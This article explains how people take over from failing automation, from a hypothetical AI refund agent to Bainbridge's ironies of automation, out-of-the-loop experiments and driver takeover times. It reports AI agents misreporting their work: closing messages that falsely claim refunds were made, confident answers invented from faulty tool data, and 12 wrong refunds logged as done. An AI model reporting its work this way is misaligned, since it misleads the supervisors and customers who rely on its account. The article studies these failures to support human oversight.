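# Taking over from an AI agent that fails mid-task

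## What does it mean to take over a task from an automated agent?

In the study of automation, takeover is the point at which a person begins to control something that a machine had been controlling. A pilot takes over when the autopilot disconnects, and a driver takes over when a self-driving system reaches the limit of what it can handle. Psychologists and engineers have studied takeovers for decades, mostly in cockpits, control rooms and cars. Takeovers now happen in office work too, because people give whole tasks to AI agents and often don't check on them until the work stops.

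An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a payment system. Its supervisor is the person who set the goal and is responsible for the result, but does not carry out the steps. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) likewise include in their definition that an agent acts on a user's behalf with little direct supervision.

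An agent works in a loop. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, divide each step into a thought, an action and an observation. The model writes out its reasoning about what to do next, then calls a tool, for example by sending a command to a terminal. It reads the tool's output before writing its next thought. The runs they studied averaged 28 steps for repairing software and 33 for work in a terminal, and the longest reached 200. The record of these actions, tool outputs and messages is called the trace. It may be the only account of what happened for a supervisor who was busy elsewhere.

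### A refund job that stops partway

In a hypothetical case, a shop has charged 400 customers twice, and a supervisor tells an agent to refund them. The agent stops partway through. Its log lists 260 refunds as done. It has sent the payment service 2 more requests but received no confirmation, so that money may or may not have moved. It has not started on the remaining 138. The supervisor does not know that 12 of the 260 refunds were for the wrong amount.

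Control over this job has three layers. The goal layer is what the job should achieve, which is to refund each customer's extra charge exactly once. The plan layer is the order of work and the rules, such as looking up both charges, refunding the second, waiting for a confirmation and only then logging the refund. The step layer is the individual actions, such as each lookup and payment request. Here the supervisor set the goal, and the agent controlled the plan and the steps. A takeover, in the strict sense, happens when the supervisor starts to control one of the layers the agent had controlled. A handback happens if control of that layer later returns to the agent.

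The three layers simplify a scheme that Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who study people and machines as joint systems, set out in 2005. In their scheme, targeting sets the goal, monitoring follows the situation and produces plans, regulating chooses the immediate target values, and tracking makes the small corrections that hold them. Targeting corresponds to the goal layer, monitoring to the plan layer, and regulating and tracking together to the step layer. The match is loose. In *A framework for describing interaction*, Lundberg and Johansson (2020) sort the same four activities under why, what and how, and split targeting between why and what.

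*Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from flying. Heading for the destination is targeting, watching the flight path is monitoring, deciding to reduce speed ahead is regulating, and adjusting the speed is tracking. All four happen at once, and trouble on one layer can spread to another, as *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control* (Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, 2003) shows for driving. In the refund job, one bad lookup on the step layer spoils the result for one customer, while a bad rule on the plan layer spoils it for every customer it applies to.

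Hollnagel and colleagues also rated how far each layer of driving had been automated: high for tracking, medium for regulating, and low for monitoring and targeting. An AI agent takes over much more of the higher layers. The refund supervisor handed over the rules as well as the actions, so they have more to take back than a driver using cruise control.

### What a supervisor can do

People use "taking over" loosely for several different acts. Stopping the agent halts its actions and changes nothing else. Redirecting it means giving it new instructions, such as to skip customers who have already complained to their bank, while the agent still chooses and carries out the steps. Taking over its steps means sending the remaining refunds oneself. Repair means correcting what the agent has already done, in this case finding and fixing the 12 wrong refund amounts. Sent payments are rarely easy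 to reverse, so repair often needs a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets one nobody can undo. For example, a customer who received too little gets a second, smaller payment.

Whether a supervisor is redirecting an agent or taking over from it depends on how much the new instructions specify. A supervisor who dictates the exact order and rules, and leaves the agent only the lookups and requests, has taken over the plan layer. Lundberg and Johansson expect people to want to be able to change the goal, the priorities, the type of plan, the way the system carries it out, or the resources it may use, even when the system could act alone.

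Existing products offer part of this range. Feng and colleagues examined 22 agent systems and found two mechanisms for transferring control, interruption and takeover. The user can interrupt the agent by pausing or stopping it at any point, or take over by working directly in its environment, as in OpenAI's browser agent Operator, or by doing some of the steps in its workflow. They leave open whether the system should abort, complete or roll back an action already in progress. The refund job has two such actions, and stopping the agent doesn't determine what happens to either of them or correct the error for the 12 customers with the wrong amount.

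### How agents fail

What the supervisor has to do depends on how the agent failed. In a stall, the agent stops making progress and does not explain why. It may have halted, or it may still be running, for example in an endless loop where it repeats tool calls and gets nowhere. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this loop among the common failures of agents in real use and recommends a hard limit on the number of rounds. A reported error is easier to deal with because the agent states that it could not do something. A silent failure is an error that the automation neither notices nor reports.

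Silent failures are common enough to matter. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs, of which 1,730 failed. In 753 of the failed runs, the agent admitted that it could not finish, passed the customer to a person or asked how to proceed. In another 616, about 36% of the failures but only 6% of all runs, the agent's closing message included a false report that an action had taken place. In one example, an airline agent confirmed a $686 refund that did not appear in the database. The remaining 361 runs were ambiguous because the closing message matched both descriptions or neither.

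That share was 47% of failures in the retail tasks but 3% in the telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the state of the system independently of the agent. Advani cautions that one such setting cannot establish the cause of the difference. Still, the refund job looks more like the retail case, because the customers will check their own accounts eventually but not while the agent works.

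Some silent failures begin in the tools. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes responses that look successful but do not answer the agent's request. A billing system that returned the wrong charge for 12 customers would produce the error in the refund job. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports experiments with faulty tools in which 6 to 26% of the affected runs ended in a confident, made-up answer. In these runs, the agent accepted the bad data on first contact, before retrying anything or drifting from its goal.

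Agents are also poor at catching their own errors later. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents noticed their first mistake only about one time in seven when nothing was visibly broken. Outside feedback rescued many runs. Agents repairing software overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved 72% of those tasks, because a failing test exposed the error. Agents doing general computer work usually noticed their first mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks, because their environment gave them less useful feedback. A payment service is among the less helpful environments, since it confirms that money has moved but can't detect that the amount was wrong.

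The refund job contains two kinds of failure. The first is the stop, which is a stall if the agent sends no message and a reported error if it sends one explaining the problem. The second is the 12 wrong amounts, a silent failure that happened earlier and is unrelated to the stop. A supervisor who deals only with the stop will send the last 138 refunds and close the job without correcting the 12 wrong amounts.

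### Five conditions for a successful takeover

For the supervisor to get all 400 customers the right amount, five things have to hold. Time pressure affects all five, so it isn't listed separately. A driver may have seconds to take over, and the refund supervisor perhaps a day.

**The supervisor notices the failure.** The stop is easy to miss if the agent runs in the background and sends no message. The wrong amounts are harder to notice because their log entries look the same as those for correct refunds. Spot checks can also miss them. A supervisor who checks 20 of the 260 refunds at random against the original charges has a 37% chance of picking none of the 12 wrong ones.

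A person taking over usually can't find the error by reading only the end of the trace. Rahman and colleagues found that 84.1% of failed runs in software and computer work ended on a step that was correct in itself. Automatic checks also miss failures. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) followed a personal-assistant agent that had been in continuous use since March 2026, with 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks. People found about 70% of its silent failures by looking at the output, and the checks kept passing during most incidents. Wu's figures cover only one system and leave out any failures that nobody discovered.

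**The agent stops.** If it is only waiting and resumes while the supervisor works through the 138 customers, both may refund the same people, and the shop will have more wrong payments to recover. The agent must also leave the task in a state from which someone else can continue, and stopping promptly does not ensure that.

**The successor can understand the state of the work.** The successor is whoever continues the interrupted job, whether the supervisor, a colleague or another agent. The log divides the customers into three groups, which are done, unconfirmed and not started. There are actually four, because the 260 customers marked done include 248 correct refunds and 12 wrong ones. Resending the 2 unconfirmed requests may pay those customers twice, and skipping them may leave them unpaid, so the successor has to check with the payment service before doing either.

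With 400 similar refunds this is tedious but feasible. Other jobs are much harder to reconstruct, because agents now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The usual measure comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR rates a task by how long a human expert needs for it, and an agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) was reporting that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

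These figures measure difficulty, and METR notes that agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. An agent that fails late in a long task may therefore leave hours of work that the successor has not seen, equal to a day or more of human work. Agents still fall short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

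The first mistake may be far back in the trace. In Rahman and colleagues' software runs, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. Late errors are therefore often consequences of an early one, and a successor who fixes only what is visibly broken at the end may leave the cause in place. Using another model to find the first mistake may not work, since the best of six leading models they tried found it in fewer than a third of the runs.

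**The supervisor needs the skill to do the task.** They have to know what the right refund is when a customer used a voucher or returned half the order, and how to correct an overpayment without charging the customer a third time. They didn't need to know any of this to set the goal. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation erodes such skill because people no longer practice it.

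**The supervisor needs the access and tools to act.** The agent may have worked through a direct connection to the payment service, while the supervisor has only a customer-service screen that handles one refund at a time. At three minutes each, the 138 outstanding refunds would take almost seven hours. The supervisor may also have permission to start the agent but not to issue refunds. In that case a colleague in the finance department becomes the successor and has to work out where the 400 refunds stand.

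## Why should taking over from automation be hard?

The best-known answer comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants with some examples from cockpits. It begins with an engineer who thinks human operators are unreliable and tries to design them out of the plant. The engineer automates everything they know how to automate and leaves the rest to the operator. The operator usually has to check that the automation is working, and take over or call someone more experienced when it isn't. Bainbridge argued that automation also removes much of what a person needs to do either task.

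### Skill and knowledge

She began with manual skill. An experienced operator, for example, brings a process smoothly to a new temperature with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced operator makes the temperature swing above and below the target. The experienced operator has a better sense of timing and of gain, which is how large a correction to make for a given error.

The swings come from correcting by more than the error. Suppose the temperature is 10 degrees too high and each correction takes full effect before the next one. An operator who corrects by exactly the size of the error removes it in one move. One who corrects by 1.8 times the error leaves the temperature 8 degrees too low, then 6.4 too high, then 5.1 too low, and the swings slowly die out. At 2.2 times the error, the temperature goes from 10 degrees too high to 12 too low and then 14.4 too high, and the swings keep growing.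 In general, correcting by *k* times the error (a gain of *k*) multiplies the error by (1 − *k*) at each step, so the process settles only if *k* is between 0 and 2. Poor timing has a similar effect, because an operator who acts again before the first correction has worked corrects the same error twice.

Bainbridge thought that people lose these refinements in particular when they stop practicing, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent months watching may now be an inexperienced one. Researchers have since tried to measure how fast this happens. An inexperienced operator can't act on a prediction and has to wait for feedback after each move. If the reading then looks wrong, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged their own correction. Undoing their own mistakes adds to their work when something has probably gone wrong with the plant and it needs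 unusual handling. Bainbridge concluded that the person taking over should be more skilled and less busy than average.

Diagnosing a fault takes knowledge as well. An operator facing an unfamiliar problem has to invent a strategy, which requires a good understanding of how the process behaves. Bainbridge argued that people develop this knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked, and that they retrieve it easily only if they use it often. Classroom teaching without practice gives people facts that they don't fully understand and soon forget. Bainbridge also reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

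Training can't fully prepare operators to take over, because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Written procedures can't cover every case either, so operators have to fill the gaps. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. She also noted that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may require the most spending on training, since operators get so little practice on the job.

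### Knowing the current state

A skilled and knowledgeable operator may still be unable to take over at once. Bainbridge used the term "working storage" for what someone in control of a process keeps in mind about it. Besides current readings, this includes predictions and decisions the operator has already made, such as what they intend to do next, and it takes time to build up. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't get that time and must act on very little information.

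The refund supervisor is in a similar position. Someone who had sent the first 260 refunds by hand would remember that voucher orders were awkward and that one customer had two accounts. They would probably also know why they had left a payment unconfirmed. The agent's log may contain some of this, but the supervisor has to find it and work out what it means.

### Watching a machine that usually works

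Watching an automated system is hard too. Bainbridge cited experiments on vigilance, going back to Norman Mackworth's in 1950, which found that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. Plants therefore use automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm has stopped working. Some plants made operators write down readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but people could write down the numbers without noticing what they were.

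Even an attentive operator can't check in real time that a control system is following its rules, because engineers install the system to decide faster than a person, weigh more factors and apply its criteria more exactly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an impossible task. If engineers brought in the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough for the job, it is unclear why that judgment should be good enough to check the computer's decisions.

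She drew two design rules from this. The first is that if people must check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods and a pace they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. The second is that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can control it. This has happened in flight. The agent that logged 12 wrong refunds as done breaks the second rule.

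Operators seem to have understood their position. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. In her view, skilled operators know they could take over if necessary, while those without skill have a boring job with a lot of responsibility and no chance to acquire the abilities it requires.

### Shutting down or keeping going

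Bainbridge described the problem as a paradox in which automation gives the operator a task that is "only possible for someone who is in on-line control" after taking that control away. How much this matters depends on whether the process can simply stop.

Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she recommended that the plant do so automatically, so that nobody has to take over in a hurry. An aircraft in flight can't shut down, and shutting down some plants is too complex or expensive, so a person or an automatic system has to keep them stable. If the process stays stable without intervention for several minutes, a person can use the time to work out what is happening. If it can fail within seconds, as a pressurized-water reactor can, knowing its recent state wouldn't help. Such a process needs a reliable automatic response, and Bainbridge wrote that nobody should build it if that response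 is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Between these cases, operators may be able to gain time with a few responses that they have practiced on a realistic simulator until they are automatic.

### Experiments on people out of the loop

*Ironies of Automation* argues from examples, and some of the evidence it cites goes against its argument. Bainbridge cited work by Arye Ephrath and Laurence Young in which people controlled a single variable better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another study she cited, pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside were abnormal and more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, probably because the autopilot freed them to think. Automation can therefore reduce an operator's awareness of a task and still leave them more attention for the problem that matters.

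In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies an expert's rules, and varied how much control people kept over the decisions. The expert system then failed, and people had to decide for themselves. Endsley and Kiris measured how long they took and how good their situation awareness was, meaning whether they knew what was happening, what it meant and what was likely to happen next.

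Low situation awareness was associated with slow decisions after the failure. This was evidence for the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who no longer take part in control lose track of the task and perform worse when they regain control. The problem was smaller when people kept an intermediate level of control. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it. Their result supports Bainbridge's point about working storage more than her point about skill, because people don't lose a skill during an experiment.

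Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined this study with 17 others in a meta-analysis in 2014. The studies used very different tasks, so the team ranked the conditions within each study by degree of automation and by result, then computed how well the two rankings matched. Their measure, Kendall's tau, takes the number of pairs of conditions that the two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. With three degrees of automation there are three pairs, so two matches and one mismatch give (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. A value of +1 means the result always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

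| What the studies measured | Number of studies | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better performance in normal operation and worse performance after a breakdown. Wickens named this pattern the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The statistical evidence is fairly solid for both performance results but borderline for workload and situation awareness.

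Individual studies' results vary widely around the averages. Endsley and Kiris's experiment scored −0.84 for both situation awareness and performance after the failure. In Endsley's later, larger comparison of levels of automation with David Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people did a dynamic control task. Situation awareness rose with automation (+0.60), and performance after a failure barely changed (+0.03). The method is also coarse, because Onnasch and her colleagues counted any difference that wasn't statistically significant as a tie. A tau of zero may therefore only mean that a study was too small to detect anything.

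They also looked for the point at which automation becomes risky. Medical automation, for example, can draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or deliver it through an infusion pump. Six of the studies compared automation that only supplied or analyzed information with automation that also helped choose the action. In these six, more automation correlated with better normal performance (+0.68) and worse performance after a breakdown (−0.90). The team concluded that people who still choose the actions themselves stay better prepared to take over. The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the same team had carried out both.

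A study of twelve professional pilots gives the idea some independent support. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets, and the pilot either kept control of weapon release or left that to the computer too. Pilots who kept the final decision responded faster on a monitoring task. This shows they were more alert, but not that they would have coped better with a failure.

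The agent in the refund job is far beyond this boundary because it both chooses and sends the refunds. A more cautious design would have the agent list the double charges and let the supervisor approve each refund. This would keep the supervisor involved but save much less work.

### Does the effect appear in real control rooms?

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubt that these findings apply to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only 4 of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis had used anyone other than students. In one of those four, airline pilots' routine performance was better with more automation. Another, with 20 air traffic controllers, scored zero on every measure in the meta-analysis, although the controllers had done better with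 an automated aid in normal situations (p = 0.01). They also tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid, but not significantly (p = 0.14).

Jamieson and Skraaning also had their own data, from simulators that reproduce a whole nuclear control room. Their talk *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) revisited four earlier studies. In one, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power while operators helped it through failures. The operators had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant, so the study seemed ideal for observing the out-of-the-loop problem. The researchers searched performance data, videos and interviews for signs of it and picked out 17 probable episodes. After experts analyzed these episodes, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected drop in performance was absent.

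Another of the four compared different degrees of automation in following written procedures. More automation made routine work more efficient, while performance after a failure, situation awareness and workload did not change. However, most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone instead of in crews, and they didn't have to use the automated procedures.

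The strongest of these experiments dates from 2002, and Jamieson and Skraaning published it in full as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Eight licensed crews worked through procedures under four conditions, from manual to highly automated. They began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief system, and one valve stuck open. The automated procedure could not continue, and the crew had to find a way to close off the leak. Later disturbances in the same session made the stuck valve a problem again. More automation made no detectable difference to the crews' workload or to how well they handled the failure, and their situation awareness increased.

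Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation) that this did not test their claim. Their main objection was that a valve had failed while the system guiding the crew still worked, and a working aid would be expected to help people deal with a broken valve. In a proper test, the aid would disappear or give wrong advice. The objection is reasonable, but the stuck valve did stop the automated procedure partway, and the crew had to continue from there. An AI agent that reports an error and stops puts its supervisor in much the same position.

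Their criticism of the situation awareness measure is harder to answer. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings were, and the researchers compared these with experts' ratings. As Wickens and colleagues noted, an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open, which someone taking over needs to know. Crews had also had time to work out what was going on before they gave their ratings, so the ratings are weak evidence of what anyone knew at the moment of failure.

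Wickens and colleagues also complained that the experiment had no measure of routine performance, and that Jamieson and Skraaning had played down what the operators said. The crews reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased, and the trend was statistically clear. Jamieson and Skraaning gave it little weight because performance hadn't changed, and have suggested that unfamiliar technology or a dislike of automation could explain it. That is possible, but the crews may also have been struggling more and making up for it with effort, which wouldn't appear in their scores.

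The last objection was that eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference. Jamieson and Skraaning answered this well in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) by adding data from two more scenarios. This raised the estimated chance of detecting an effect to 94%, and they still found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). That estimate depends on the size of the effect being sought, so they could still have missed a small one. They kept their skeptical conclusion, and both sides were still arguing over the same experiment in 2024.

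Other realistic studies haven't settled the matter. *Impact of Automation* (Balfe and colleagues, 2015) tested levels of automation in railway signaling. At the highest level, workload was lowest and performance varied least between signalers, both in normal running and during disruptions. But the automation could still help during a disruption, so the signalers did not have to take over from it. In a 2021 talk for NASA, Wickens restated the trade-off and added that automation can reduce the harm by making its workings visible, which supports situation awareness.

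Studies of students doing laboratory tasks they have just learned therefore give the trade-off reasonable support. For experienced professionals, there is little evidence for or against it. Expertise probably gives people some protection, since a licensed operator who loses track of a plant knows where to look. A supervisor who has never issued a refund lacks that protection. Jamieson and Skraaning have also criticized experimenters for relying on sudden, unexplained losses of automation, when real failures are more varied. Very little of this research covers automation that keeps running but produces plausible wrong results, as AI agents often do when they fail.

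### When the task can wait

Bainbridge ended her paper by remarking that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have no time pressure, and that they are less effective under it. Many software tasks can wait. For example, the refund supervisor can stop the agent and return to the same 400 customers in the morning.

Her argument about manual skill then mostly doesn't apply. A queue of unsent refunds doesn't oscillate, so working through it doesn't require a fine sense of gain and timing. Working storage still matters, but the supervisor can rebuild it slowly, and lacking it leads to hours of reading instead of an accident. They can rebuild it only if the necessary facts exist somewhere. A plant operator who arrives early can check the plant's current state on instruments, but the refund supervisor starts from a log that is wrong about 12 payments.

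A supervisor's knowledge depends less on how much time they have. During a pause, they can look up how vouchers work or ask a colleague, unlike an operator facing a fast failure. But a pause doesn't give them the kind of understanding that Bainbridge thought came only from use and feedback. Without that understanding, they may not realize that a particular order is a special case with a rule to look up.

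The limits of monitoring hardly depend on time pressure, because someone has to notice a failure before they can pause the agent. An agent that runs for hours without trouble is as dull to watch as a control panel. Time does help with checking, because a supervisor can recalculate a finished refund at leisure, whereas nobody can check a fast computer's decisions as it makes them. But recalculating all 260 refunds would use up much of the time the agent had saved.

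When a website is down or an attacker is inside a company's network, stopping the agent doesn't stop the damage. Whoever takes over is under time pressure, more like the pilot than the refund supervisor.

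## How long do drivers need to regain control of a car?

Most measurements of people taking over under time pressure come from studies of driving. Researchers have asked thousands of drivers, mostly in simulators, to take back control of a car that had been driving itself. Estimates of how long this takes range from under a second to about 40 seconds, largely because the studies measured different things.

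Takeover time runs from the car's request that the driver take control to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Drivers usually need longer to regain situation awareness, meaning they know where the other cars are and where they are heading. They can need longer still to hold the car steady in its lane. A driver can therefore be counted as having taken over before being aware of the surrounding traffic or able to steer steadily.

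Most of the studies concern level 3 automation, as defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At this level the car steers, brakes and monitors the road. The driver may read or watch a film but has to take over when the car signals. At level 2 the car also steers and brakes, but the driver has to keep watching the road.

### The first deliberate input

To respond to a request to take over, a driver has to notice it, work out what is wrong, choose what to do, and get their hands and feet back to the controls. Many researchers measure response time up to the point when the driver has turned the steering wheel 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal 10% of the way.

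*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Across 520 experimental conditions, the average takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 seconds, so the drivers had no reason to hurry.

Many of the experiments compared two conditions directly, which shows what lengthens takeover time:

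| Condition | Average change in takeover time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s | six or more studies |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s | six or more studies |
| First takeover instead of the second | +1.00 s | six or more studies |
| No takeover request | +0.58 s | six or more studies |
| Looking at something without holding it | +0.29 s | six or more studies |
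| Request by sight only, instead of sound or vibration | +1.41 s | five or fewer studies |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | five or fewer studies |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | five or fewer studies |

The time budget is the time between a system's request that the driver take over and the moment it stops controlling the car. Drivers with a longer budget use the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so their slower response doesn't show that they are struggling. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish how fast drivers can respond from how fast they choose to. Holding a phone does hinder drivers, because they have to put it down first. Tasks that occupied only hearing or thought had no clear effect on response speed, and neither did age, although some experiments compared people of about 20 with people of about 70.

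The effect of traffic is less certain than the table suggests. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covered 51 studies, linked heavier traffic to shorter takeover times. Traffic may give drivers both more to check and more reason to hurry.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied takeovers when nothing dangerous was happening. Twenty-six people drove on a simulated motorway at 70 mph, either reading a newspaper or watching the system, and took over when the car signalled them to. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Those reading the newspaper took longer, and their times varied more. Eriksson warned that a time limit taken from emergency studies, such as 7 seconds, could make drivers swerve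 or brake harshly during a routine takeover.

### Knowing what the traffic is doing

A driver can start steering without knowing much about the traffic. In a 2013 simulator experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers had their hands on the wheel after about 1.5 seconds but scanned their mirrors only after about 3, as Lu, Coster and de Winter report in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017). The mirror scan came later than the average first input in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis. A driver who has been reading also lacks what Bainbridge called working storage, and has to build up a picture of the road before planning anything.

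Lu and colleagues measured how quickly people form a mental picture of the traffic around them. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road from the driver's seat, with four or six other cars. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each one, people placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked how fast each was going compared with their own car.

People's counts of the cars stopped improving once clips reached about 7 seconds, and their accuracy in placing the cars stopped improving at about 12 seconds. Their judgments of speed were still improving at 20 seconds, the length of the longest clip. To check this, Lu and colleagues made two versions of each clip that ended at the same moment but started at different times. People who saw the longer version judged speeds better in 23 of the 24 pairs.

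To tell whether it is safe to change lanes, a driver needs to know how fast nearby cars are going as well as where they are. A car 20 meters behind in the next lane will draw level in 8 seconds if it is going 2.5 meters per second faster than the driver's car, but it will never draw level if both are going at the same speed.

People's eye movements suggest why judging speed takes longer. At first they looked about equally at the road ahead and the mirrors. Later they looked mostly at the road and switched between the two less often. They probably located the cars before following individual ones. People who felt they had too little time did not perform measurably worse.

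Real takeovers probably take longer than this. The participants came from an engineering university, knew that a test would follow and had no other task to put aside. No car in the clips changed lanes or braked. On the other hand, a driver doesn't need to know about every car and can often ignore those behind.

In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016) tested how much warning drivers need to anticipate latent hazards, which are places where danger could appear, such as a spot where a pedestrian might step out. Drivers in a simulator did another task for over a minute without looking up. Then, 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard, a tone signaled them to take over. Drivers who had been in control throughout detected nearly 40% more hazards than those who got 4 seconds of warning. Drivers needed at least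 8 seconds to anticipate hazards as well as if they had never stopped driving.

In another simulator experiment, 50 people played a game on a tablet while the car drove, and had to take over as they approached each of eight latent hazards. Those with 4 seconds of warning looked at 29% of the hazards on average, and those with 6 seconds looked at 47%, still less than half. Nobody drove by hand throughout, so the experiment can't show how many hazards an ordinary driver would have missed.

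A quick first action is therefore weak evidence that someone understands the situation. In the refund job, the supervisor could send the next refund within a minute of opening the log and still not know that two payments are unconfirmed.

### Holding the car steady

People sometimes quote 15 or 40 seconds as the time a driver needs to take over. Both figures come from *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), which measured what happened after the automation had switched off. The data came from 37 drivers on a simulated motorway. The automation switched off every 6 minutes in one drive, and in another when the driver had looked away from the road ahead for 10 seconds. In both drives, the driver steered for at least a minute before the automation came back on.

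Merat and colleagues tracked drivers in 5-second steps for the first minute after the automation switched off. They measured how far the car wandered within its lane and how many small, quick steering corrections the driver made. Both were low for the first 10 seconds, which the team interpreted as a lag before the drivers had really resumed control rather than as good driving. Both then rose sharply between 10 and 15 seconds and settled after 35 to 40 seconds.

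Drivers were visibly back in control after about 15 seconds but still unsteady, and their steering settled after 35 to 40 seconds. Merat and colleagues also found that drivers took 15 to 20 seconds to bring their gaze back to the center of the road when the automation had switched off because they were looking away. Their gaze stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds.

A lag of 10 seconds is much longer than takeover times of 2 or 3 seconds, probably because nothing on the road demanded a quick response. A driver's first small movement of the wheel could also count as an input long before it showed up in these measures.

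Merat and colleagues found that drivers did better when the automation switched off at regular intervals than when it switched off only while they weren't looking at the road. With regular intervals, drivers made more steering corrections, and their minimum speed averaged 29.5 meters per second instead of 26.5. The researchers concluded that expecting the change helps, but their comparison can't establish this because inattention may explain the difference.

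Researchers have suggested that about 40 seconds might be a comfortable transition time. At 70 mph, a car covers about 1.25 kilometers in that time. A 40-second warning would not necessarily produce steady steering from the start, because drivers can check the traffic during the warning but may need to steer the car to get the feel of it back.

### Why the average misleads

Takeover times are skewed, with most fairly short and a few very long. A budget of 5 seconds can therefore still be too short for the slowest drivers, even though it is well above the average of 2.72 seconds.

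Suppose that individual drivers' takeover times have a mean *m* of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation *s* of 1.4 seconds, and that they follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow the normal bell curve. The logarithms then have variance σ² = ln(1 + *s*²/*m*²) = 0.235 and mean μ = ln *m* − σ²/2 = 0.883. The median driver takes e^μ, or 2.4 seconds. The 95th percentile is e^(μ + 1.645σ), or about 5.4 seconds.

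On these assumptions, about 7% of drivers take longer than 5 seconds, so about 70,000 in a million takeovers would come too late. About 1.4% take longer than 7 seconds and 0.2% longer than 10.

The standard deviation in this example is assumed but realistic. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) lists 28 conditions from three experiments, in which the standard deviation between drivers ranged from 0.80 to 1.84 seconds. Zhang and colleagues give a similar figure of 1.45 seconds, but it measures how much the averages differ between conditions, not how much drivers differ from each other.

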